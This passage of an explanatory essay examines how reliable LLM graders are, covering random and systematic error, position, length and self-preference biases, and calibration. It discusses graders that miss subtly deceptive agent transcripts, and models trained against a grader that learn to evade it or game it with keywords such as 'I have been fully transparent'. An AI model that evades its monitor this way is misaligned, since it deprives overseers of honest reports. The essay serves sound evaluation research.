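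For example, suppose one model deceives in 2% of transcripts and another in 4%, and a grader catches 80% of deceptive transcripts but also flags 10% of honest ones. The grader will flag 11.4% of the first model's transcripts and 12.8% of the second's. It ranks the models correctly, but it makes the first look almost six times as deceptive as it is. It also makes the two look nearly equal, although the second deceives twice as often. Recovering the true rates would require estimates of s and f, which have to come from human labels.

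Grading errors make the ranking less certain too. With 1,000 transcripts from each model, a perfect grader would put the two models in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. The grader in the example would do so about 17% of the time, because the difference it measures is smaller and its mistaken flags add noise. With 10,000 transcripts from each model, that grader's risk would fall to about 0.1%. Averaging works here as it does in search, but comparing models on rare faults takes far more than 50 test cases.

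More transcripts will not help if s or f differs between the models. Suppose the model that deceives in 4% of transcripts does so subtly, and the grader catches only 30% of these cases. It catches 90% of the other model's cases and wrongly flags 2% of honest transcripts from each model. The grader then flags 3.1% of transcripts from the more deceptive model and 3.8% from the less deceptive one, so the ranking is wrong however many transcripts it reads. The ranking could also be wrong if one model writes longer transcripts. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked language models to highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles and found that the models had particular trouble when only a short passage in a long article was relevant. A grader may have similar trouble finding a single misleading sentence at the end of a long coding session.

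Training can also create such a difference. If a developer trains a model against the grader that later evaluates it, the model may learn to avoid what the grader detects without becoming more honest, much as the Waterloo team's system rose to fifth place without serving searchers better. The grader would then wrongly favour this model over one that did not have this training. Comparing the two requires a grader that was not used to train either model, and preferably one that does not miss the same things as the training grader.

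## Whether model graders' errors are random or systematic

Suppose that 4% of an AI agent's transcripts are deceptive, and that a grader mislabels 10% of the deceptive transcripts and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag about 13% of all transcripts as deceptive, because there are far more honest transcripts to mislabel. If the errors are random and independent from run to run, a team can grade every transcript five times and take the majority label, which will reduce the flagged share to about 4.8%. If the grader mislabels the same transcripts on every run, the flagged share will stay at 13% however many times the team repeats the grading.

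The first kind of mistake is random error and the second is systematic error. Most graders make both. Repeating the grading and taking a majority gives each transcript the label the grader is most likely to choose. The majority of many runs will almost always be right if the grader has a 70% chance of getting the transcript right on one run, and almost always wrong if it has a 30% chance.

The balance between random and systematic error matters for all four views of agreement. Inferring quality from agreement works only when graders' mistakes are independent, so random error weakens that inference little. The objection that graders can agree and still be wrong is about systematic error. The claim that rankings stay the same despite disagreement also holds under systematic error, provided that the error affects every system equally. When two graders read a vague rule differently, they will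 disagree consistently, though possibly neither is wrong.

A grader's labels can vary for four reasons, which call for different tests and remedies:

| Source of variation | How to isolate it | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Rerun the same model and prompt on the same transcript | More runs |
| Prompt wording | Reword the prompt without changing the rule | Several wordings |
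| Choice of grader | Give the same transcripts to several models | Several graders, if they err in different directions |
| A feature of the answer, such as its length | Change only that feature | Nothing, unless the team can vary the feature at random |

### Repeated runs of one grader

*Rating Roulette* ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompts and settings. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. In another, they compared two chatbots' conversations, and their verdicts varied more between runs. On the conversations, Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.27 to 0.56, and even the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

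The results for summaries allow a rough estimate of how much of the error was random. If a grader had the same chance p of being right on every summary in every run, a majority of three would be right with probability p²(3 − 2p). The table compares this prediction with the majority's actual accuracy. Accuracy here is the average of a grader's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones.

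| Grader | Alpha between runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Majority of three if all error were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Llama 3.1 got about half of the possible gain from voting, and Qwen3 about an eighth. The most accurate grader was also the most consistent, and it repeated most of its remaining mistakes. Some of these may be mistakes in the human labels, since each summary had only one label. But the pattern matches the jury results of Yang and colleagues, where repeated votes from Qwen3 models contained nearly the same mistakes.

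A developer can also switch off random sampling, so that the model gives almost the same output on each run. *Rating Roulette* reports that this hurt accuracy, but the drops were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that switching off sampling made the graders consistent but no more accurate.

*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* explains why this consistency can mislead. A fixed random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, reproduces one draw from the model's range of possible answers, so even an unlucky draw will look stable. When three graders judged the same answers 100 times with different seeds, agreement among them was between 0.395 and 0.469 in half of the repetitions, but the full range was 0.167 to 1.00. A team that had fixed the seed could have reported any of these figures and got the same one on every rerun.

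*The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. Its figures for consistency within a grader (86%) and agreement between graders (76%) are not directly comparable. The 86% is the average share of runs that matched the grader's own most common verdict. Two single runs of the same grader would match less often, between 76% and 86% of the time if we ignore ties. The 76% is the share of questions on which the two graders' most common verdicts matched (22 of 29). Taking the most common of 50 verdicts removes most of the random error, so the remaining disagreement is probably a stable difference between the models. In three of the seven mismatches, one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner.

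The average also combines two groups of questions. In one group of 14, only 2.9% of runs departed from the most common verdict, compared with 23.6% in the other group of 15. The study used pairs of similar quality, so a grader would probably be more consistent on ordinary material. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the departure rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

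On average, a majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time. The paper treats any departure from the 50-run majority as an incorrect outcome, but that majority is only the grader's most common judgment. Eleven runs are enough to identify that judgment but don't show whether it is correct.

For scores, the same point has a simple formula. If a grader's average score for an answer is off by b, and single scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the average of n runs is

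b² + σ²/n

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, σ was about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. If the grader's scores were also half a point too high on average, averaging ten runs would reduce the expected squared error from 0.61 to about 0.29, and more runs could not bring it below 0.25.

### Small changes to the prompt

A team usually writes one prompt and keeps it, so any error from the wording is the same for every transcript. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested a second prompt with the same meaning on ten questions. The most common verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Some of these changes were probably random, because each verdict came from only 20 runs and several questions were nearly tied.

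*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* made much smaller changes to the prompt, adding typing errors, inserting line breaks or replacing a few words with synonyms. It tested seven models at a temperature of 0. The researchers used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate the quality of each answer separately from how each version of the prompt turns quality into a score. For each version, they measured how much quality varied among answers that received the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of these measurements across versions by their mean, and counted a result of 0.10 or less as consistent.

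No grader was consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o scored 0.06 for the fluency of summaries, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.03 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers but 1.08 for their complexity. These figures can't be compared with the five cases in 20 above because they aren't shares of changed labels. Graders can vary a little between runs at a temperature of 0, which may account for part of the apparent effect of wording.

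More detailed instructions usually made the graders less sensitive to wording. The paper also recommends asking the grader to reason step by step, but its results are mixed on this. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of a dialogue, detailed instructions reduced its sensitivity to wording from 0.28 to 0.10, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01. Adding the reasoning step made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria. A team should therefore test its own grader with a few reworded prompts instead of assuming that a longer prompt will make it more consistent.

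Substituting synonyms will not reveal a problem in the rule itself. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had three models grade whether responses complied with AI developers' published rules. In one test, a user said that a friend was unconscious beside a pool and asked for the steps of CPR while waiting for an ambulance. OpenAI's rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Three models gave detailed instructions, and every grader marked all three responses as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's narrow wording, which the graders applied literally. More runs, synonyms or graders would have produced the same verdict, so the rule needs to be rewritten.

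### Lenient and strict graders

Scores can vary much more between graders than between repeated runs of the same grader. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation in *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for models in public administration. One grader scored the same 200 outputs ten times, and three graders from different developers scored 200 outputs once each. Depending on the criterion, the standard deviation between graders was two to four times as large as the standard deviation between runs. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the repeated runs used a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed.

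Much of the disagreement was about strictness. For faithfulness (whether a source supports an answer), GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score on 90% of outputs. It required the source to state a causal link explicitly, and marked down answers without one even when they matched the reference answer exactly. Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could reasonably infer. Dalerci and colleagues kept the strict grader because public authorities need answers that stay close to their sources. This seems reasonable if readers know which standard the scores reflect.

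In *SpecEval*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most permissive grader and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and the compliance rates they gave the same model could differ by more than nine percentage points. This matters for the study's main result because each company's model graded its own responses against its own rules. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time and OpenAI's 75.9%. That 5.7-point gap is smaller than the largest difference between graders, and OpenAI's responses had the strictest grader. Ahmed and colleagues found similar results when they averaged all three graders, which makes the comparison more credible.

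An average over graders shows the typical level of strictness, which may not be the right level. Human labels could not show whether it was. Three people labelled 60 responses, and their pairwise kappas were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Most responses were compliant, which lowers kappa, but the labels still provided almost no common standard for judging whether a grader was lenient.

Leniency is also easy to confuse with the effect of rare labels. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models judge whether passages were relevant to search queries from two TREC collections. With yes-or-no labels, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated only 2% to 11%. Yu and colleagues concluded that all the models share a bias toward overrating.

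But most of the passages were not relevant, so there were many more chances to overrate than to underrate. The published kappas imply that human assessors had marked about 27% of passages as relevant in the 2019 collection and 15% in the 2020 one. The error rates for each kind of passage are then as follows:

| Grader | Irrelevant passages marked relevant (2019, 2020) | Relevant passages marked irrelevant (2019, 2020) |
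|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52%, 52% | 14%, 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26%, 22% | 41%, 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 29%, 26% | 28%, 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28%, 27% | 23%, 19% |

Only Gemma was clearly lenient. Llama was more likely to reject a relevant passage than to accept an irrelevant one, and Mistral made both mistakes at about the same rate. All four models would still have overestimated how many passages were relevant. Qwen3, for example, marked about 35% of the 2020 passages as relevant, more than twice the share that humans marked.

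In an alignment evaluation with rare faults, a grader may overreport deception for the same reason, and telling it to be more lenient might only make it miss more real cases. The team should calculate the error rate separately for faulty and clean transcripts before changing the rubric.

### The position of an answer

When a grader compares two answers, the test for position bias is to swap them and ask again. A grader that responds only to content will choose the same answer both times, but one that chooses whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, will choose a different answer after the swap.

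Yu and colleagues found such contradictions in 24% to 45% of comparisons, although human judges had rated one passage in each pair more relevant. Yang and colleagues used LLMBar, the set of misleading pairs, and found that swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% from the MiniMax models. Across their eight graders, the more accurate models changed their verdicts less often.

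The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This suggests that graders choose by position when they can't tell which answer is better. That doesn't fully explain weak graders, because the models in Yu and colleagues' study contradicted themselves on almost a third of pairs that combined a best passage with an irrelevant one.

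Position bias differs between graders. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries for which a grader's verdict depended on the order they were shown in. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases, and it chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of them and the first in both orders in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 cases and a much weaker preference for the second summary.

GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second answer too, by 273 cases to 27. Yet *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that the same model favoured the first answer on 72% of questions. The tasks and prompts were different, which alone may explain the reversal. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* also paired GPT-4o-mini's own answers with GPT-4o's, and acknowledges that the model's preference for its own answers could explain part of the result.

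How biased a grader appears also depends on the measure. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders on pairs of answers shown in both orders, and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. This ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A grader that favoured the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half would score zero, even if order decided every verdict. Studies should therefore also report how often swapping the order changes the verdict.

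The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Randomising the order requires only one grading per pair and turns the bias into random error, which averages out over many pairs but shrinks the measured differences between systems. If position decides 30% of a grader's verdicts, a system that deserves to win 70% of comparisons will appear to win 64%. Researchers can also estimate the order effect statistically, as *DIAL* (2026) does.

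Order can affect grading even when the grader scores one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of items within a scoring rubric. For the least biased of its graders, balancing the order instead of keeping it fixed changed which answer scored highest in 21% to 38% of cases. Balancing did not always bring the scores closer to human ratings, because it left other biases in place.

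People show order effects as well. Eisenberg and Barry reported in 1988 that the order in which people saw document descriptions influenced their judgments of relevance. The effect builds up over a series because each document changes how people see the next. A model that grades each transcript in a new session, with only one transcript per prompt, avoids this problem because it has no earlier transcript for comparison. For both people and models, the remedy is to vary the order.

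### The length of an answer

Longer answers often contain more useful material, so a grader may have learned to treat length as a sign of quality. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the grader's verdict. A correlation is a useful warning sign of bias, but it could also arise because the grader correctly prefers more complete answers.

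A better test of bias towards longer answers is to make an answer longer without improving it. Yang and colleagues did this by adding a fixed, harmless piece of padding. On their measure of the bias, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.55 and the MiniMax models about 0.13, so a stronger grader reduces the bias considerably but does not remove it.

Yu and colleagues had another model shorten or expand passages and check that the meaning had stayed the same. The graders consistently gave the shorter versions lower relevance labels. Expansion raised the labels of passages that had scored low but sometimes lowered those of passages that had scored high, so the graders did not simply reward length. Some of the lower labels for shortened passages may have been right, because a summary can keep the main meaning but lose the detail that made a passage a good answer.

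In an alignment evaluation, length is a particular concern when one model writes more than the other. If the grader scores long explanations more leniently, the wordier model will look more honest on every run. The team can limit the length of answers, or compare the models only on answers of similar length. If the ranking changes, length probably contributed to the original ranking.

### A grader's own answers

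Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. It can occur even when the grader does not recognise its own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A model's own phrasing usually has low perplexity for that model, which may lead it to give such text higher scores. The same bias could also favour answers from other models in the same family.

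A model may give its own answers high scores because they are good. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared how ten recent models scored their own answers and those of other models. The raw differences ranged from 1.09 points in favour of the model's own answers (Kimi K2.6) to 0.90 points against them (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). The apparent self-preference disappeared when the study controlled for other differences between the answers. Labels identifying whose answer a grader was reading did shift its scores in both directions, so a team should remove model names from transcripts before grading.

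Researchers have tried several ways to control for answer quality when measuring self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the scores a model gave its own answers with the scores three other models gave the same answers, which it treated as a gold standard. It found that the style of the answers and the data used in the last stages of training both affected self-preference. The method relies on the three reference models being accurate, and their own biases may affect the result.

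*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures self-preference on questions where the grader's own answer was worse than another model's. It compares how often the grader votes for its own bad answer with how often it votes for an equally bad answer from a model of similar ability. Suppose a grader prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and a similar model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Only the extra five points would count as self-preference, and the other 35 would be attributed to the question being hard to grade.

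Recent studies with controls still find some self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and compared these rankings with those of outside graders. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the outside graders did, and the two GPT models showed the largest effect. The order of the models by self-preference changed when the study used scores or wins instead of ranks. Ranks are probably the fairest basis, because a half-point difference from a generous grader may mean less than one from a strict grader.

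Ahmed and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 each slightly favoured their own responses. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference, but they had only 40 outputs from each grader's own model, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Some graders therefore seem to favour their own responses, but usually by much less than raw comparisons suggest. The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a different family than the models under test, and to check close results with a second grader.

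### Apologies and keywords

Some features of an answer often accompany the right label without being a reason for it. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) examined several in safety grading. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, safe answers on topics with a lot of misinformation often cite sources, and refusals often include an offer to help with something else. A grader may come to treat any of these as a sign of safety. The paper relates the offer of help to the halo effect, in which people who like one thing about a person judge their other qualities more favourably.

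The researchers tested for this by adding the same apology, citation or offer to different answers and checking whether the grader's preference changed. The added text must not contain information relevant to the rule. In the case of the deleted test, "Sorry for the delay" should not affect a label for honesty, but "Sorry, I deleted the failing test" should, because it tells the user what happened.

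Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on relevance by adding one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, another listed the words without answering, and a third repeated the query. When the sentence repeated the query, Gemma marked most of the irrelevant passages as perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen3 were mostly unaffected.

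When the added sentence did answer the query, most models gave the passage one of the two middle grades. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. But a middle grade seems fair for a passage with one useful sentence and nothing else on the subject. The results for the other two added sentences are better evidence of a bias towards keywords.

A transcript may similarly contain words from the rubric. For example, an agent that writes "I have been fully transparent" gives the grader a keyword for honesty. The team could add this sentence to some transcripts that people have labelled deceptive and count how many the grader changes from fail to pass. If many change, the team should remove the agent's commentary from transcripts before grading and leave only its actions.

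### Lancaster's errors in model grading

Each of Lancaster's four indexing errors has a counterpart in a grader that reports a list of faults, with a possible systematic cause and a test for it:

| Indexing error | Grading error | Possible systematic cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many or too few subjects | Too many or too few faults | A strict or lenient grader | Compare the number of faults that several graders report on the same transcripts |
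| Term too general | Fault category too general | Vague or overlapping categories | Plant a specific fault and check which category the grader chooses |
| Important subject omitted | Serious fault missed | A long transcript or a reassuring apology | Plant the same fault with and without the suspected cause |
| Plainly wrong subject | Fault that did not occur | A keyword in the transcript | Add the keyword to a clean transcript |

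The case in the last row closely resembles the apple-tree errors in the US National Library of Medicine's automatic indexing. The indexing program and a grader misled by a keyword make the same mistake for the same reason, and both will repeat it wherever the word appears.

The comparison fails in several places. With a single yes-or-no label, the first and third errors look the same. A grader that missed the deleted test and one that detected it but classified it as harmless will both output "not deceptive", and we might be able to distinguish them only by reading their written reasons.

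Lancaster's list also has no category for position bias or self-preference, because an indexer describes one document at a time and doesn't have to decide whether it is better than another. Errors in numerical scores don't fit well either, since a score of 4 that should have been 3 is neither an omission nor a wrong subject.

Finally, the list does not separate random errors from systematic ones. A grader that misses a serious fault once may catch it on the next run, or may miss every fault of that kind. To find out which, the team has to regrade the transcript several times, then change the feature it suspects of causing the error and grade the transcript several more times.

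## Whether a grader's confidence shows which labels are wrong

If graders were less confident about the labels they get wrong, people could check the doubtful labels and accept the rest. This would be cheaper than regrading every transcript several times, which also doesn't reveal the mistakes a grader repeats on every run. Indexing researchers first attached probabilities to labels more than 60 years ago, though for a different purpose.

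### Index terms with weights

In ordinary indexing, a term either applies to a book or does not. In 1960, M. E. Maron and J. L. Kuhns proposed probabilistic indexing, which gives each term a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the probability that a reader whom the book would satisfy would use that term to ask for it. In the earlier public library example, a probabilistic indexer would assign both "heart attack", with a weight of 0.7, and "myocardial infarction", with a weight of 0.3.

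The catalogue can then rank books as well as retrieve them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reader who searches for a term wants a particular book is proportional to the term's weight for that book multiplied by how often readers want the book. Suppose "heart attack" has a weight of 0.7 for a book on heart attacks and 0.2 for a cardiology textbook that readers want three times as often. The products are 0.7 and 0.6, so the first book ranks slightly higher. This works only if the weights are accurate, and indexers assign them by guessing how readers behave.

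Automatic indexing programs usually produce a score for each term, which a library can use to decide what people need to check. It could, for example, accept terms that score above 0.8, send those between 0.4 and 0.8 to a librarian and discard the rest. However, a librarian who sees only the proposed terms may not notice that a subject is missing. Martin Toepfer and Christin Seifert addressed this problem in 2018 with a second model that predicts how completely the terms cover a document. ZBW, a German library for economics, turned the idea into a program named Qualle. A grader that lists faults can also miss some, and its high confidence in "overstated the result" is not evidence that it detected a deleted test.

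### Measuring calibration

A grader is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its labels that prove correct, so that about 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right. To measure this, researchers sort the labels into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 labels:

| Confidence | Labels | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
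|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points

The Brier score is the average over all labels of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.95, a correct label adds 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The score for the whole table is 0.207, and lower is better.

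Confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. In the example, a confidence of 0.72 for every label would improve the Brier score slightly, to 0.202, but nobody could use it to choose which labels to check.

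A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the constant confidence and 0.62 for the grader in the table.

Overconfidence is easier to fix than a low AUROC. If the team replaced the three confidence levels with 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, ECE on these labels would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.193. AUROC would still be 0.62, because confidence would still rank the labels in the same order.

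### Where a grader's confidence comes from

One source of a confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to the label. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the model assigns 0.9 to "deceptive" and 0.1 to "honest" at the point where the label goes, the grader's confidence in "deceptive" is 0.9. This method takes only one run, but the model's developer has to make the probabilities available. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic has never made them available for Claude, that Google stopped doing so with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI does so for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

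Another option is to ask the grader to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model, though the answers tend to cluster on a few round numbers. The team can also run the grader ten times and use the share of runs that agree, at about ten times the cost. These methods can give quite different results. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

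Agreement between runs is the easiest of the three to misread. Suppose a grader labels a report "honest" whenever every sentence in it is literally true, and 30 of 100 transcripts mislead the user with true sentences. If it gets the other 70 right and returns the same labels on all ten runs, its confidence is 100% for every transcript but its accuracy is 70%. Its ECE is 30 points, and its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong labels.

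Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar result with exam questions. Students gave GPT-4.1 each of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the runs agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were about as accurate. Agreement was still weakly related to correctness for every model, so it is some evidence that an answer is right, but it should not be read as the probability that it is. These results may not hold to the same degree for grading.

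### How overconfident graders are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared all three sources on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, of five of their 14 graders.

| Grader | Stated number | Agreement over ten runs | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
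| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between runs for nine of the 14 graders, but no source of confidence was best for all 14. DeepSeek-R1 did better with repeated runs, partly because the majority label from ten runs was right more often than the label from a single run (85% against 77%).

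The errors in the table may be too large. Some weaker graders scored far below 50% on what should be a choice between two answers, and Tian and colleagues do not explain why. In a later test on the same number of JudgeBench pairs, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were each about eight points more accurate than in Tian and colleagues' test. Whatever lowered the accuracy would also have made the graders look more overconfident.

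Hsiao found smaller calibration errors on an easier task, checking whether a source text supports a claim. With an ordinary prompt, the ECE of the stated confidence was 12.7 points for GPT-5.4, 13.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second prompt warned the models that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue for both answers before deciding. ECE fell to 9.1, 11.2 and 8.1 points, and the warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The older GPT-4o was better calibrated than all three, with an ECE of 8.0 points on the first prompt and 4.1 on the second. The warning would probably make an underconfident grader's calibration worse.

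Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the later JudgeBench test in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which compared 17 graders. They focused mainly on Jev, the decision model that Fernandes and Pereira tested on search. On JudgeBench, 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes came with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% of GPT-6 Astra's and 12% of Jev's. This comparison makes Jev look better than it should, because Jev made many more mistakes than GPT-6 Astra. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, 6.5% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 2.0% of GPT-6 Astra's.

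Calibration results also depend on the answer key, because a grader that is confident and right will look overconfident where the key is wrong. When graders checked 3,000 answers against supplied evidence, Jev had a slightly better Brier score than GPT-6 Astra (0.196 against 0.213). A person then reviewed the disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers. Both graders had disagreed with the original label on 26 of these answers, and in 24 of those cases the evidence did not support the label. With corrected labels, GPT-6 Astra had the better score on the sample (0.032 against 0.062).

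Confidence was a poor guide to Jev's mistakes in two situations. When the wrong answer in a pair was written more elaborately, AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two answers had a similar style. When Jev had to spot false claims in chatbots' responses without a reference text, its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance. It agreed with the human labels on only 53.5% of 200 responses, but its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 did little better, with 56% agreement and an average confidence of 0.96. This is worrying for alignment evaluations, which often have no reference text either.

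### Passing doubtful items to a stronger grader or a person

In selective grading, a team accepts a grader's label if the grader's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the item to a stronger grader or a person. Li and colleagues used Jev as the first grader and GPT-6 Astra as the second. With a threshold of 0.9, Jev passed 31.5% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra, and these contained 85% of Jev's mistakes. Together, the two graders were right on 93.4% of pairs and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right on 92.5%. The combination was more accurate because the two models made different mistakes.

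Most of those pairs came from a benchmark on which Jev was already as accurate as GPT-6 Astra. On two new sets where Jev was much weaker, the system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy only when it sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 Astra, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. Selective grading also can't correct mistakes that both graders make. On JudgeBench, Jev got 75 pairs wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got 15 of those wrong too.

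The confidence threshold has to come from human labels on the same kind of material. Saha and colleagues describe work on search in which Takehi and colleagues used a few human relevance judgments to calibrate a model's scores, then sent the low-confidence cases to people. A small sample can easily suggest a threshold that is too lenient. In simulations by Li and colleagues, thresholds that looked good enough on the sample later lost more than two points of accuracy 40% to 50% of the time. Allowing for sampling error cut this risk to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

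In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) turned this kind of allowance into a formal guarantee. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, say 10% for each. The method starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step, and at each step it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.

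Suppose 100 labelled items are above a threshold of 0.95, and the grader disagrees with people on four. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 8%, so the threshold passes. At 0.90 there are 200 items and 16 disagreements. The observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the method stops and keeps 0.95.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more items for people to label. Jung and colleagues therefore developed a method called "simulated annotators". It shows the grader examples of one annotator's past choices, repeats this with other annotators' examples, and averages the resulting label probabilities. When GPT-4 Turbo compared summaries, the method had an ECE of 3.9 points, compared with 19.6 for the plain token probability.

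A chain of three graders with a target of 90% agreement on summaries labelled 56% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4 Turbo's labels whenever its confidence was 0.9 or higher covered 90% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of splits.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled items and the new ones are random draws from the same population. A team that sets the threshold with an old model's transcripts and then grades a new model breaks this assumption. Jung and colleagues tested a similar case, with different chatbots for the two sets, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. The result is encouraging for ordinary chatbots, but the test did not cover a model that has learned during training to avoid what the grader detects.

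The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted items. If 2% of transcripts are deceptive, a grader that never flags anything will easily pass a 90% target. A team that cares about missed deception needs a separate guarantee for deceptive transcripts. To show with 90% confidence that the grader misses no more than 10% of them, the team would need at least 22 deceptive transcripts above the threshold, with none missed. Finding 22 would take about 1,100 random transcripts at a rate of 2%.

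### Prediction intervals for scores

Conformal prediction can put an interval around a grader's score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests nine versions of the method. In the simplest, people score a calibration set, and the team measures the gap between each human score and the grader's. With 99 items and a target of 90%, the team sorts the gaps from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that gap is 1.2 points, a new grader score of 3.4 gets an interval from 2.2 to 4.6, which contains the whole-number ratings 3 and 4. On average, at least 90% of such intervals will contain the human score.

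An interval can be reliable but too wide to be useful. With GPT-4o mini grading on a scale from 1 to 5, one of the more cautious methods produced intervals averaging 1.15 points wide for a summary's consistency with its source and 2.87 for its coherence. On four sets of reasoning problems, the average widths were 3.0 to 3.8 points, out of a possible 4. Another method produced narrower intervals, but on one of the reasoning sets only 69% of them contained the human score. A team should therefore check on separate items how often the intervals contain the human score, even if the method comes with a proof of coverage.

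The proof assumes that the calibration and test items are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. As with selective grading, the guarantee holds only on average, so coverage could be 95% on ordinary answers and much lower on the rare bad ones.

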